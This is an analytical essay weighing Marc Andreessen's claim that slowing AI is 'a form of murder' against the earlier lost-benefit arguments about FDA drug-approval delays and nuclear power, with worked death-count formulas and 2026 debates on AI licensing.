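# Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder", and its precedents in drug regulation and nuclear power

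## What Andreessen claimed and how the argument works

According to the lost-benefit argument, whoever delays a useful technology is responsible for the harm it would have prevented in the meantime. Since the 1970s critics have used this argument against the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold in the country. Advocates of nuclear power have made the same argument about the coal that power stations burned instead of uranium. In October 2023 the American investor Marc Andreessen applied it to artificial intelligence in unusually harsh terms, writing that if someone holds back an AI that would have prevented deaths, those deaths are a form of murder.

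Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, co-founded the software company Netscape, and in 2009 founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. The firm would probably lose money if AI development slowed. Its website, which carries Andreessen and Horowitz's *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), lists AI and health among its areas of investment. Shaywitz (2025), in *The Future of AI and Health, Part II*, reports that the firm announced a $7.2 billion fund in April 2024 and a $500 million biotechnology fund, paid for by the drug maker Eli Lilly, in January 2025. This interest does not make Andreessen's argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the numbers behind it. He also advises the government as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast page from the Washington think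 tank CSIS.

The claim appears in Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), an essay of about 5,200 words made up largely of short declarations that begin "We believe". Andreessen argues that technology is the only perpetual source of economic growth and that everything good depends on growth. In a passage on intelligence, he calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says present-day medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He writes that AI could fix "scores of common causes of death", naming car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. The passage ends with the two sentences that drew the most notice: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives ..."

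404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, presented the claim as one about regulation, but the word "any" makes Andreessen's sentence broad enough to cover a company that chose to pause its own work. Murder requires a person who commits it, and Andreessen does not identify one. Later in the essay, under the heading "The Enemy", he insists that the enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, and lists deceleration among those ideas.

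### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI would prevent some deaths that now occur (a factual claim, and a forecast).
2. Slowing AI postpones the day when it starts to prevent them (factual).
3. So some people die during the delay who would otherwise have lived (factual; it follows from the two claims above).
4. Those who slow AI are responsible for these deaths (moral).
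5. Their responsibility amounts to murder (moral, and partly a matter of what "murder" means).

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that some kinds of AI will save some lives. Whether slowing AI delays saving those lives depends on what is slowed. A rule on the largest general-purpose models might not affect the software in self-driving cars. A drug designed by AI must still go through clinical trials, and if the trials are the bottleneck, delaying AI by a year could delay the drug by much less.

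The moral claims depend on premises that Andreessen does not state. One is that preventing a rescue is as bad as doing harm. An investor who declines to fund a cure and an official who forbids its sale both leave patients without it, but many people would judge the official more severely for stopping somebody else from helping. On that view, the murder charge has more force against a ban than against a voluntary pause. Murder in the ordinary legal sense also requires an intention to kill or something close to it, which a legislator who slows AI in the hope of preventing deaths does not have. The phrase "a form of" allows for a looser sense of murder, but Andreessen does not explain what that sense is.

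The factual half of the argument also does not establish the moral half. A delay can cause some deaths and still prevent more than it causes, so even a simple count of lives cannot show that the delay was wrong unless the net effect is known.

### The basic sum

The balance has a simple form:

**net deaths from delay = (D × s × t) − H**

Here D is the number of deaths each year from some cause, s is the share of those deaths that the technology would prevent, t is the length of the delay in years, and H is the number of deaths from the technology itself that the delay avoids. The manifesto contains no figure for any of the four, though it does contain figures on other subjects, such as the share of a technology's value that its creators capture (about 2%) and the population the world could reach (50 billion or more).

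Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 1,000,000 people a year and a regulator delays an AI system for two years. In that time, the system would have prevented 10% of deaths from the disease but killed 50,000 people itself. The delay allows 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 2 = 200,000 deaths that the system would have prevented and avoids the 50,000 it would have caused, so 150,000 more people die than without the delay. The table keeps the disease and the two-year delay fixed and uses other invented values for the remaining two numbers.

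| Share prevented | Deaths the technology causes | Net deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 30% | 50,000 | 550,000 |
| 2% | 50,000 | −10,000 (the delay saves lives) |
| 10% | 300,000 | −100,000 (the delay saves lives) |

With 50,000 deaths on the harm side, the delay saved lives overall if the share prevented is below 2.5%. Someone who is unsure whether the share is 2% or 10% therefore cannot say whether the delay killed more people than it saved.

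The formula counts the technology's full annual benefit from the first day, but real technologies spread over years. If a two-year delay makes the whole course of adoption happen two years later, the long-run loss is still two years of the full annual benefit, but most of it falls in the years when adoption would have been rising fastest. If developers catch up afterwards, the loss is smaller. If engineers use the delay to make the technology safer, the deaths they avert later also belong in H.

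Andreessen's three examples vary in how well they fit the sum. Road deaths occur at a fairly steady yearly rate, so D is easy to find. Pandemics come irregularly, so any yearly figure is an average over a long and arbitrary period. Friendly fire kills few people by comparison. Andreessen does not claim that H is zero. In Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*, a podcast interview, he agreed that criminals could use AI to plan better crimes and terrorists to plan better attacks. The manifesto's sentence about murder does not mention such harms.

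### Seen and unseen deaths

A regulator deciding on a new product can wrongly approve a harmful one or wrongly delay a beneficial one. Both errors can kill people. When a harmful product is approved, the victims can be identified, doctors can connect their injuries to the product, and lawyers and reporters follow up. When a beneficial product is delayed, people die of the disease they already had. Nobody can tell which of them the product would have saved, and most of their families never learn that it might have existed.

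The French economist Frédéric Bastiat described this asymmetry in a classic 1850 essay on what is seen and what is not seen. In its best-known example, a boy breaks a shopkeeper's window. Onlookers see the glazier earn money from the repair and conclude that the damage is good for trade. They do not see the shoes or the book that the shopkeeper would have bought with the same money. Bastiat argued that an economist has to count both the seen and the unseen effects.

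In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis called the murder line an obvious truth, but said it had bothered some people and asked Andreessen to defend it. Andreessen answered that millions of people die each year from the smoke of wood and other biomass they burn at home because the world has not brought them modern energy, and that these deaths are hard to see from outside the village. He argued that people die in the same way when medical advances do not happen "because we are trying to hold back AI". Drawing on Bastiat's principle of the seen and the unseen, he concluded that such deaths are "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

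Bastiat's principle supports only half the argument. It justifies counting the people who die during a delay among the delay's harms, but it does not settle who is to blame for their deaths. One can agree that a death from an untreated cancer is as bad as a death from a bullet and still deny that the official who asked for another year of testing committed murder.

When a regulator rightly refuses a dangerous product, the people saved are as invisible as the victims of a wrongful delay, because they never know they were at risk. A full count of unseen lives would include them too.

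The principle does favour Andreessen's side in explaining how regulators behave. In a podcast transcribed in StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen asked Horowitz to imagine being the new head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1973. Approving reactors would bring little glory, while another accident would make the job miserable. Even an official who cares equally about every life has reason to refuse too much, because only wrongful approval leads to public blame. This gives grounds to expect a bias towards delay, though its size in a given agency is an empirical matter.

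### Who has to prove what

Much of the dispute concerns the burden of proof. Under pre-market approval, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged it safe and, for drugs, effective. The precautionary principle is a broader family of rules that allow or require restrictions on an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Weak versions only permit governments to act on incomplete evidence, but Andreessen attacks a very strong one. In the Huberman Lab interview, he described the principle as a demand that inventors prove a technology will have no negative effects before they release it, and objected that no engineer can prove this. His objection is sound against that version but weaker against drug approval, because regulators routinely accept medicines with known side effects if the benefits are large enough.

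In the manifesto, Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and blames it for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. His firm has since turned the complaint into a policy proposal. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay on the a16z website, McCune (2025) asks lawmakers to presume innovation legal unless someone clearly shows it to be dangerous, to regulate the use of AI and not its development, and to make regulators justify their rules. This reverses the burden of proof used in pre-market approval. McCune also makes a milder version of the lost-benefit argument, saying that if governments hamper an innovation early, people may never learn what lives it could have saved, but does not call this murder. The essay's historical example, American aviation in the 1920s and 1930s, is awkward for opponents of all deceleration, because McCune attributes part of the industry's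 slow growth to the late arrival of coherent federal oversight.

### The authors' defence

The podcast with Horowitz first aired in October 2023, shortly after the essay appeared, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reposted it under the same title on 1 January 2026. The two partners answered listeners' questions for about an hour. Early on, Andreessen granted that people have used virtually every technology, starting with fire, for both good and bad. At the end, a listener asked which part of the essay was most controversial. Horowitz had expected it to be the economics. Andreessen said most of the attacks had been on him more than on the ideas, joked that the ideas must therefore be excellent, and said he would like to see more substantive responses.

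Horowitz thought that even the more thoughtful critics had misread the essay as a call for "technology gone wild". He took its only question to be whether society will keep doing new things or stop them at the start, as it did with nuclear fission. In his view, builders then fix problems as they appear, much as people have kept working on internet crime since the internet's early days. He added that critics wanted more "on the one hand, on the other hand", which he thought didn't belong in a manifesto.

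This position is more moderate than the manifesto's. Fixing problems as they appear will sometimes mean slowing down, and the manifesto condemns "any deceleration". Neither partner addressed this conflict, and the sentence about murder does not come up in the StationLM transcript.

### How close the link to the FDA is

Andreessen's debt to Bastiat is documented, but there is no record that he drew on critics of drug regulation. The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints", offered in place of endnotes, that includes both Bastiat and the economist Milton Friedman, a prominent critic of the FDA. But Andreessen cites Friedman in the body of the essay only for the observation that human wants are infinite, and the FDA comes up neither there nor in the conversation with Horowitz. Andreessen may have criticised the agency elsewhere. Without such a statement, only a shared form of argument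 connects his claim about AI to the older complaint about drug lag (the delay before a drug that is ready for use, or already on sale abroad, wins approval).

In a podcast on health care that Shaywitz summarises, Andreessen criticised regulation in general, blaming the sector's high costs and poor results on subsidised demand and on excessive regulation that constrains supply. In another interview, Hanania's *Flying X-Wings into the Death Star*, he described a study of heart and lung trials in which new medicines stopped showing benefits once researchers had to declare in advance what they were testing for. He said one possible explanation was that the older medicines had never worked either, so many drugs now on the market may do nothing. That possibility weakens the drug-lag critics' argument, because late approval of a drug that prevents no deaths would not have caused any.

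## Drug lag: counting deaths from late FDA approvals

Critics have quantified the lost-benefit argument more in drug regulation than in any other field. The dispute goes back to thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Germany in 1957 and eventually in more than 40 countries. When a company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 the drug was found to cause severe birth defects, and manufacturers withdrew it worldwide. It had harmed thousands of children abroad but few in the United States, where it never went on sale.

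Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Under the previous law, from 1938, a company submitted safety data and could start selling a drug unless the FDA objected. The amendments required the agency to approve each drug before sale and, as *New Rules for New Drugs* recounts, to judge its effectiveness as well as its safety. The average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty in 1967, according to Sam Kazman in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, a polemic from about 1990 that collects much of the critics' evidence.

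Kazman finds the 1962 amendments ironic, because the trouble with thalidomide was safety, not efficacy, and the 1938 law had already kept it out. Hooper and Henderson, writing for the Cato Institute (2024), point out that the FDA was still reviewing thalidomide when the birth defects came to light, and they see no reason to think it would have rejected the drug in the end. They also quote two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped it. If that is right, the delay itself protected Americans. Kelsey was worried about nerve damage, and while she waited, birth defects appeared abroad. Delay protects patients in this way only because patients in other countries take the drug first.

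### The first critics

William Wardell, a scholar of drug regulation, and his colleague Louis Lasagna compared the United States with Britain, whose medical standards were similar. Of the 98 drugs that became available in only one of the two countries between 1962 and 1971, 77 were available only in Britain. Among drugs sold in both countries, the United States was six months ahead on average in 1962–65, but Britain was 15 months ahead in 1966–71, after the amendments had taken full effect. Such a lag does not establish that anyone died, since many new drugs treat minor complaints or duplicate older ones.

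In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the costs and benefits of the amendments. He used earlier market trends to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and estimated that it had cut the number from 41 a year to 16 (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*). He then checked whether the drugs the law kept off the market were the worthless ones. If they were, drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective should have taken a smaller share of sales after 1962, and new drugs should have kept their customers for longer. He found neither. He concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

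Peltzman derived this result from drug sales and expressed it in money, not lives. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, agreed with the conclusion but thought sales a poor guide to health, because useless patent medicines had been lucrative. The slowdown in new drugs had also begun some months before the amendments took effect, other countries had seen a similar one, and companies may have grown more cautious on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman's partial answer was that new American drugs fell by 54% relative to British ones. A later study by Steven Wiggins, using only data from the 1970s, attributed a 60% reduction to regulation. The amendments probably reduced the number of new drugs, but it is much less clear how many lives the missing ones would have saved.

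Milton Friedman brought Peltzman's findings to the public in a *Newsweek* column in January 1973, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). In *Free to Choose* (1980), he and Rose Friedman argued that the FDA was cautious because its officials were blamed for approving a harmful drug but rarely for delaying a useful one. Andreessen later described the same imbalance at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

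Accounts from inside the agency support this. Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok quote Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. AIDS was an exception, as patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988. By then the agency had already approved the AIDS drug AZT, after a review of 107 days.

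Critics now call the people who die waiting for approval the "invisible graveyard". The phrase's origin is unsettled. Tabarrok used it in August 2015 in FEE's *A Deadly Caution*, but a blog post, *Over-Caution Bias and the Invisible Graveyard* (2018), credits it to a "Prof Williams", and it may well be older than either.

### Beta blockers

The critics' favourite example is the beta blocker, a type of drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure. The FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. Critics usually say the agency then waited until 1978 to approve the drug for high blood pressure and angina, though Kazman dates the end of the delay to 1976. Donald Kennedy, then the FDA's commissioner, defended the wait in 1978. Some beta blockers appeared to cause tumours, and the agency had wanted long-term animal studies before millions of people took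 them for years.

Wardell replied that proper use of another beta blocker, practolol, "could now be saving 10,000 lives each year" in the United States. He was referring to preventing deaths after a heart attack, a use for which the FDA approved no beta blocker until timolol in 1981. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Congress*, Lasagna later estimated that a seven-year delay had led to 119,000 deaths, or 17,000 a year, well above Wardell's figure.

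Practolol was an unfortunate choice. The British company ICI launched it in 1970, and within a few years doctors linked it to a syndrome that damaged the eyes, skin and abdominal lining. Some patients went blind and some died. ICI withdrew the tablets from general use in 1975, three years before Wardell's article. Wardell acknowledged side effects but argued that doctors could now make their harm "trivial by comparison". Even so, the FDA's delay kept practolol away from Americans while its dangers came to light elsewhere, although, as with thalidomide, the agency had been worried about a different risk.

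The example still holds in a weaker form, because other beta blockers prevent deaths after heart attacks without causing this syndrome. But the results of the large Norwegian trial that established this benefit for timolol were published only in 1981, the year of the FDA's approval. Anyone who starts counting deaths in the mid-1970s assumes that the agency should have acted on weaker evidence.

### Building a total

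Gieringer wanted a figure for all drugs, measured in lives rather than dollars. He estimated the harm that the FDA's caution had prevented by comparing reported casualties from new drugs in the United States with those in countries that had looser rules. He estimated the lives lost to delay by taking the fall in American death rates from diseases such as stroke, high blood pressure and tuberculosis, judging how much of each fall was due to drugs, and multiplying the lives saved each year by the length of the delay.

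For 1960–77, Gieringer credited drugs with reducing yearly deaths by 33 to 68 per 100,000 people, or roughly 73,000 to 150,000 deaths a year in a population of about 220 million. By this method, if all these drugs had arrived one year late, the same number of lives would have been lost in total. Spread over those 17 years, that is about 43,000 to 88,000 per decade. Gieringer himself estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade, against 5,000 to 10,000 casualties that the FDA had prevented.

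Drugs for stroke and high blood pressure account for about 80–90% of the mortality reduction, so the total depends heavily on how much of the fall in deaths from these two causes Gieringer assigned to medicine. He discounted trends already under way, but the shares are his best guesses, based on statistics and conversations with medical experts. The total also rises in proportion to the assumed delay, and a company may bring a drug to America late for commercial reasons unrelated to the FDA.

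Estimates of deaths from late approval depend heavily on which delay is counted, as with misoprostol, a drug that prevents the stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. Kazman started from an FDA estimate that such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year. He took the drug to be 94% effective, counted only the nine and a half months of FDA review, and estimated that the delay led to 8,000 to 15,000 deaths. His estimate depends on deaths falling as much as ulcers do and on everyone at risk taking the drug, and he admitted that it might never reach them all. A post on Econlib (2017), an economics website, then presented his result as a yearly figure and counted from 1985, when misoprostol first went on sale abroad, which raised the total to between 20,000 and 50,000.

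Kazman did a similar calculation for streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. About 700,000 Americans a year went to hospital with a heart attack, and 9% of them died there. The drug cut those deaths by 18%, or about 11,000 a year, so he attributed 22,000 deaths to the FDA's two-year review. He also criticised the agency for holding back TPA, a newer clot-dissolving drug. A government institute had thought TPA so superior that it stopped a trial early. In a footnote, he acknowledged a later study that cast doubt on whether TPA was better than streptokinase.

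### How much proof to ask for

Counts like these treat faster approval as a gain whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) put the question more precisely in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, where they worked out how strong the evidence from a trial should be before a regulator approves a drug. In simplified form, they looked for the standard of proof that minimises

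**expected harm = (1 − p) × α × A + p × β × B**

Here p is the probability that the drug works, α is the chance that a useless drug passes the trial, and β is the chance that a working drug fails it. A is the harm from giving patients a useless drug with side effects, and B is the harm from denying them one that works. For a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. B is larger when the disease is deadlier and there are fewer alternatives, so a regulator should accept more false approvals in those cases.

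The usual standard sets α at 2.5% for every disease. Using data on US disease burden, the three researchers found that the best value was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they assumed had no existing therapy. For prostate cancer it was below 2.5%, so the usual standard is too lenient. Tabarrok presented an early version of the model as evidence that the FDA is "far too conservative", but it supports that claim only for the deadliest diseases. A 27.9% standard would also let through more than one in four of the useless drugs that companies tested.

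The FDA has since moved towards some of the same statistical methods. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) discusses the agency's draft rules for trials that formally combine new results with earlier evidence. Combining evidence this way could shorten some trials, but the draft rules do not commit the FDA to a looser standard for deadlier diseases.

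### What happened when the FDA sped up

Figures from before 1992 support the complaint that the FDA was slow. In 1980 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster. According to Econlib, Tufts University researchers found that of 46 drugs the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986, 72% had been available abroad, on average 5.5 years earlier. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The FDA later became faster than its European and Canadian counterparts. For drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, a 2012 comparison by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA, 366 at the European Medicines Agency and 393 in Canada.

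Researchers disagree about whether faster approval made drugs less safe. Mulligan cites a 2008 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues, which found large gains for consumers and minimal loss of safety. Klein and Tabarrok say that the FDA withdrew more drugs after the reform only because it had approved more, and that the rate of withdrawal did not rise. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of their data.

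Withdrawals are a crude measure of harm. The General Accounting Office found that more than half of the drugs introduced between 1976 and 1985 had side effects that came to light only after approval. One bad approval can also outweigh many good ones. The arthritis drug Oraflex, which the FDA fast-tracked, had 72 known victims in Britain and America when its maker withdrew it in 1982. David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and colleagues estimated that Vioxx, another arthritis drug, caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States while it was on sale from 1999 to 2004. These are cases, not deaths, but they far exceed the 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade that Gieringer counted on the safety side of his comparison. By contrast, Mulligan judges that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

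FDA review is now a small part of the wait for a new drug. Under an agreement that runs to September 2027, the FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six for priority drugs. The typical path through clinical trials and review takes seven to eight years. Counting the deaths from that longer delay requires knowing which tests companies would run without being required to, and Kazman concedes that companies would do much of the testing anyway.

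BioCentury's *The podcaster-to-policy pathway poses risks to patients, innovation* (2026) describes mass firings and policy reversals at the FDA that delayed or derailed treatments for devastating diseases, although the agency was still approving good drugs. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned under pressure in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *A Less Chaotic FDA Is a Win for the White House* (2026). Delays caused by turmoil at the agency can also kill patients, but looser standards of proof would not prevent such delays.

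### "An FDA for AI"

The drug-lag argument entered AI policy in earnest in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which future models that might create such vulnerabilities would be released only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

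An undated Substack essay, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, answered Hassett by citing beta blockers and the invisible graveyard. It appears to be by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, because its writers refer to a 2023 article against AI licensing as their own, and AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* attributes that article to them. The essay argues that delaying a general-purpose model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because it holds up progress across the whole economy. It also argues that approval rules favour large companies, and that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop while a model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months. That comparison is misleading, because the figure for drugs covers everything from discovery onwards, not just the FDA's review. The essay does not estimate how many lives would be lost by delaying a model.

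The administration soon retreated. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, describes a draft order that asked companies to give the government access to powerful models 90 days before launch. Participation was voluntary, and intelligence agencies would have tested the models in secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian regulator whose decisions companies can challenge in court. President Trump still called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order "could have been a blocker". The version he signed on 2 June, which the Federal Register (2026) published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the period to at most 30 days. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Congress could still require licensing, and Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026), in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation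 and Security*, note that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal already have a bill to make evaluation compulsory.

Eight days after the signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stricter rules on AI and looser ones on drugs in the same essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026). He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. His preferred template is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He also wants the FDA to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trial stages, and to approve highly effective drugs faster.

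One can accept much of the drug-lag critique and still want to require approval for AI. Amodei treats the two differently because he thinks AI itself may bring new dangers quickly, and regulators have no experience to guide them. In medicine, he worries more that agencies will be too slow for the discoveries AI makes possible. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long waits for approval and an advantage for China. Amodei conceded that AI companies have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

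Amodei's proposals also affect each other. A drug now needs seven or eight years to reach patients, so a few months spent testing the model that designed it adds little to the wait. Those months would matter more if the FDA became much faster. Even if AI designs better drugs, trials may not shrink to a formality, because researchers also use trials to learn how a disease and a compound interact, according to Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*.

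## Nuclear power: counting deaths from plants that were not built

Andreessen's main historical example in the manifesto is nuclear power. He says the precautionary principle was invented to prevent the large-scale building of reactors, and he calls the failure to build them "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He adds, in a passage reproduced on the free-market energy blog MasterResource, that President Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. His claims about the principle's origin and Nixon's call do not hold up well.

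### The Greens, Nixon and the thousand reactors

In the Huberman Lab interview, Andreessen credited the precautionary principle to the German Greens of the 1970s. The Greens became a national party only in 1980, when precaution had been government policy for years. *The Precautionary Principle* (Cousy 1996) traces the principle (*Vorsorgeprinzip* in German) to the federal environmental programme of 1971. That programme aimed to prevent environmental damage, not just repair it, according to *Wie Umweltschutz vor 50 Jahren begann* (von Koller 2021). The government that adopted the programme supported nuclear power.

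Much of the precautionary principle's early use was against air pollution. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, finds it in German clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s. One of these laws, the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, requires operators of industrial plants to take precautions against environmental harm (Umweltbundesamt, *Precautionary principle*). These plants include coal-fired power stations.

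German law did not require the impossible proof that Andreessen describes, that a reactor will never melt down, though his claim has some basis. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allows a reactor only if the operator has taken the precautions that current science and technology require. Opponents relied on this clause in court, and in 1977 judges in Freiburg stopped a reactor at Wyhl because its design lacked protection against a burst pressure vessel. But the clause dates from 1959, when the act's stated purposes included promoting nuclear energy. In 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law did not demand absolute safety and that citizens had to accept a small residual risk.

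Nixon launched Project Independence during the Arab oil embargo, in the televised *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*. He asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to help cut the time it took to bring a nuclear plant into service from ten years to six. He set a goal of energy self-sufficiency by 1980 but did not say how many reactors to build. He also wanted power stations to switch from oil to coal, which is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's description of the project as a plan to give up fossil fuels.

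The figure of a thousand reactors may come from official forecasts. Oak Ridge National Laboratory cites a 1974 AEC forecast whose low case was 850 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or roughly 850 large reactors. A year later the AEC's successor cut that to 625 gigawatts. Andreessen's firm, a16z, repeats the claim about Nixon in *American Dynamism*, and Andreessen told Huberman that the plan dated from 1971 and was due for completion by 1980.

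### An argument from the 1970s

The claim that opponents of nuclear power were killing people by delaying it is almost as old as the opposition. In 1976 Petr Beckmann, an electrical engineer at the University of Colorado who had left Czechoslovakia in 1963, published *The health hazards of NOT going nuclear*. He dedicated it to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "and all who worship the water he walks on". In a review titled *Health hazards of not going nuclear*, Murray considered the book neither very good nor bad, but important as the nuclear lobby's first real counterattack. By 1977, Reason reported, four newspaper columnists had praised Beckmann's work, and so had the oil company Mobil in an advertisement. The book reached its tenth printing in 1985.

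In a pamphlet, *The Non-Problem of Nuclear Wastes*, Beckmann wrote that opponents could hold nuclear power back for a year or two, perhaps a decade or two. He added that waste from existing power stations killed four more Americans in each hour they spent moralising. That is about 35,000 deaths a year. There was little evidence for such a figure at the time, but it was not absurd. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed about 43,000 deaths a year among older Americans between 1999 and 2007 to particles from coal-fired power stations.

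The physicist Bernard Cohen made the comparison more systematically, above all in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990). Using a government safety study's average of 400 deaths per meltdown, he calculated that there would have to be dozens of meltdowns every year for nuclear power to kill as many Americans as coal. He still found coal more dangerous when he used the much higher death tolls preferred by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry.

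Beckmann and Cohen both thought the public paid attention to the wrong deaths. Hamilton and Manne, in *Health and Economic Costs of Alternative Energy Sources*, gave an example from the coal industry: journalists cover a large mine disaster far more than the scattered level-crossing accidents involving coal trains, which kill more people each year. Advocates of nuclear power still make this kind of argument. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2026), in *What if Chernobyl had been a coal-burning power plant?*, compare the 1986 disaster with an imaginary Soviet coal plant that generated the same amount of electricity, and conclude that the coal plant would have killed far more people.

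### Deaths per unit of electricity

To count the deaths that nuclear power prevents, researchers estimate how many people each fuel kills per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 TWh a year. They then multiply the difference between the fuels by the amount of electricity that nuclear plants supplied:

**deaths prevented = E × (c × coal rate + g × gas rate − nuclear rate)**

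Here E is the nuclear electricity in TWh, and c and g are the shares of it that coal and gas would otherwise have supplied. The best-known calculation is by two climate scientists at NASA, Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*. They used these rates, which cover accidents and air pollution from mining or drilling through to waste disposal:

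| Source | Deaths per TWh | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coal (Europe) | 28.67 | 7.15–114 |
| Coal (China) | 77 | 19.25–308 |
| Natural gas | 2.821 | 0.7–11.2 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | not given |

Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced about 95% of the world's nuclear electricity from 1971 to 2009, and gas the other 5%. On that assumption, and at the European death rates, each TWh of nuclear power prevented about 27.3 deaths (0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.821 − 0.074). Reactors generated roughly 66,000 TWh over the period, which gives 1.8 million deaths prevented. Their own total, calculated country by country and with the higher rate for China, is 1.84 million.

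The death rate for coal power could be four times higher or lower, so the total is very rough. For Germany alone, Kharecha and Hansen put the deaths prevented at 117,000, with a range from 29,000 to 470,000. The assumed replacement fuel matters even more. If gas had replaced all the nuclear electricity, the same calculation gives about 180,000 deaths worldwide, a tenth as many as with coal. Coal is a plausible assumption for most of those decades, though less so for the United States after 2008, when gas became cheap.

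Uncertainty about nuclear accidents hardly affects the result. Kharecha and Hansen's rate implies 4,900 deaths from nuclear power, though they found only 43 deaths that scientists had conclusively attributed to radiation from Chernobyl. Researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer predicted in 2006 that Chernobyl would eventually cause about 16,000 cancer deaths in Europe, which is still less than 1% of 1.84 million.

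These are deaths that existing reactors prevented. Estimating the deaths caused by *not* building reactors also requires guessing how many more would have been built. The Australian researcher Peter Lang did this in the journal *Energies* in 2017, using construction costs from seven countries that had built 58% of the world's reactors. Until the late 1960s or the 1970s, costs fell as experience grew and construction sped up. Then costs rose and construction stalled. Lang extended the early trends to 2015 and calculated that nuclear power would have cost about a tenth of what it does now. The extra reactors could have replaced up to 186,000 TWh of coal and gas power and avoided up to 9.5 million deaths.

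That is nearly three times as much electricity as all the world's reactors produced between 1971 and 2009. Lang assumes that costs would have kept falling for another four decades at a rate estimated from the industry's first years, when reactors were few and quickly growing in size. American manufacturers also sold several early plants at fixed prices below cost, so some of the apparent fall in costs may not have been real. Lang's death rates are also high. The 9.5 million deaths over 186,000 TWh come to 51 per TWh, almost twice Kharecha and Hansen's rate for European coal, even though some of the displaced fuel is gas.

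### Japan and Germany after Fukushima

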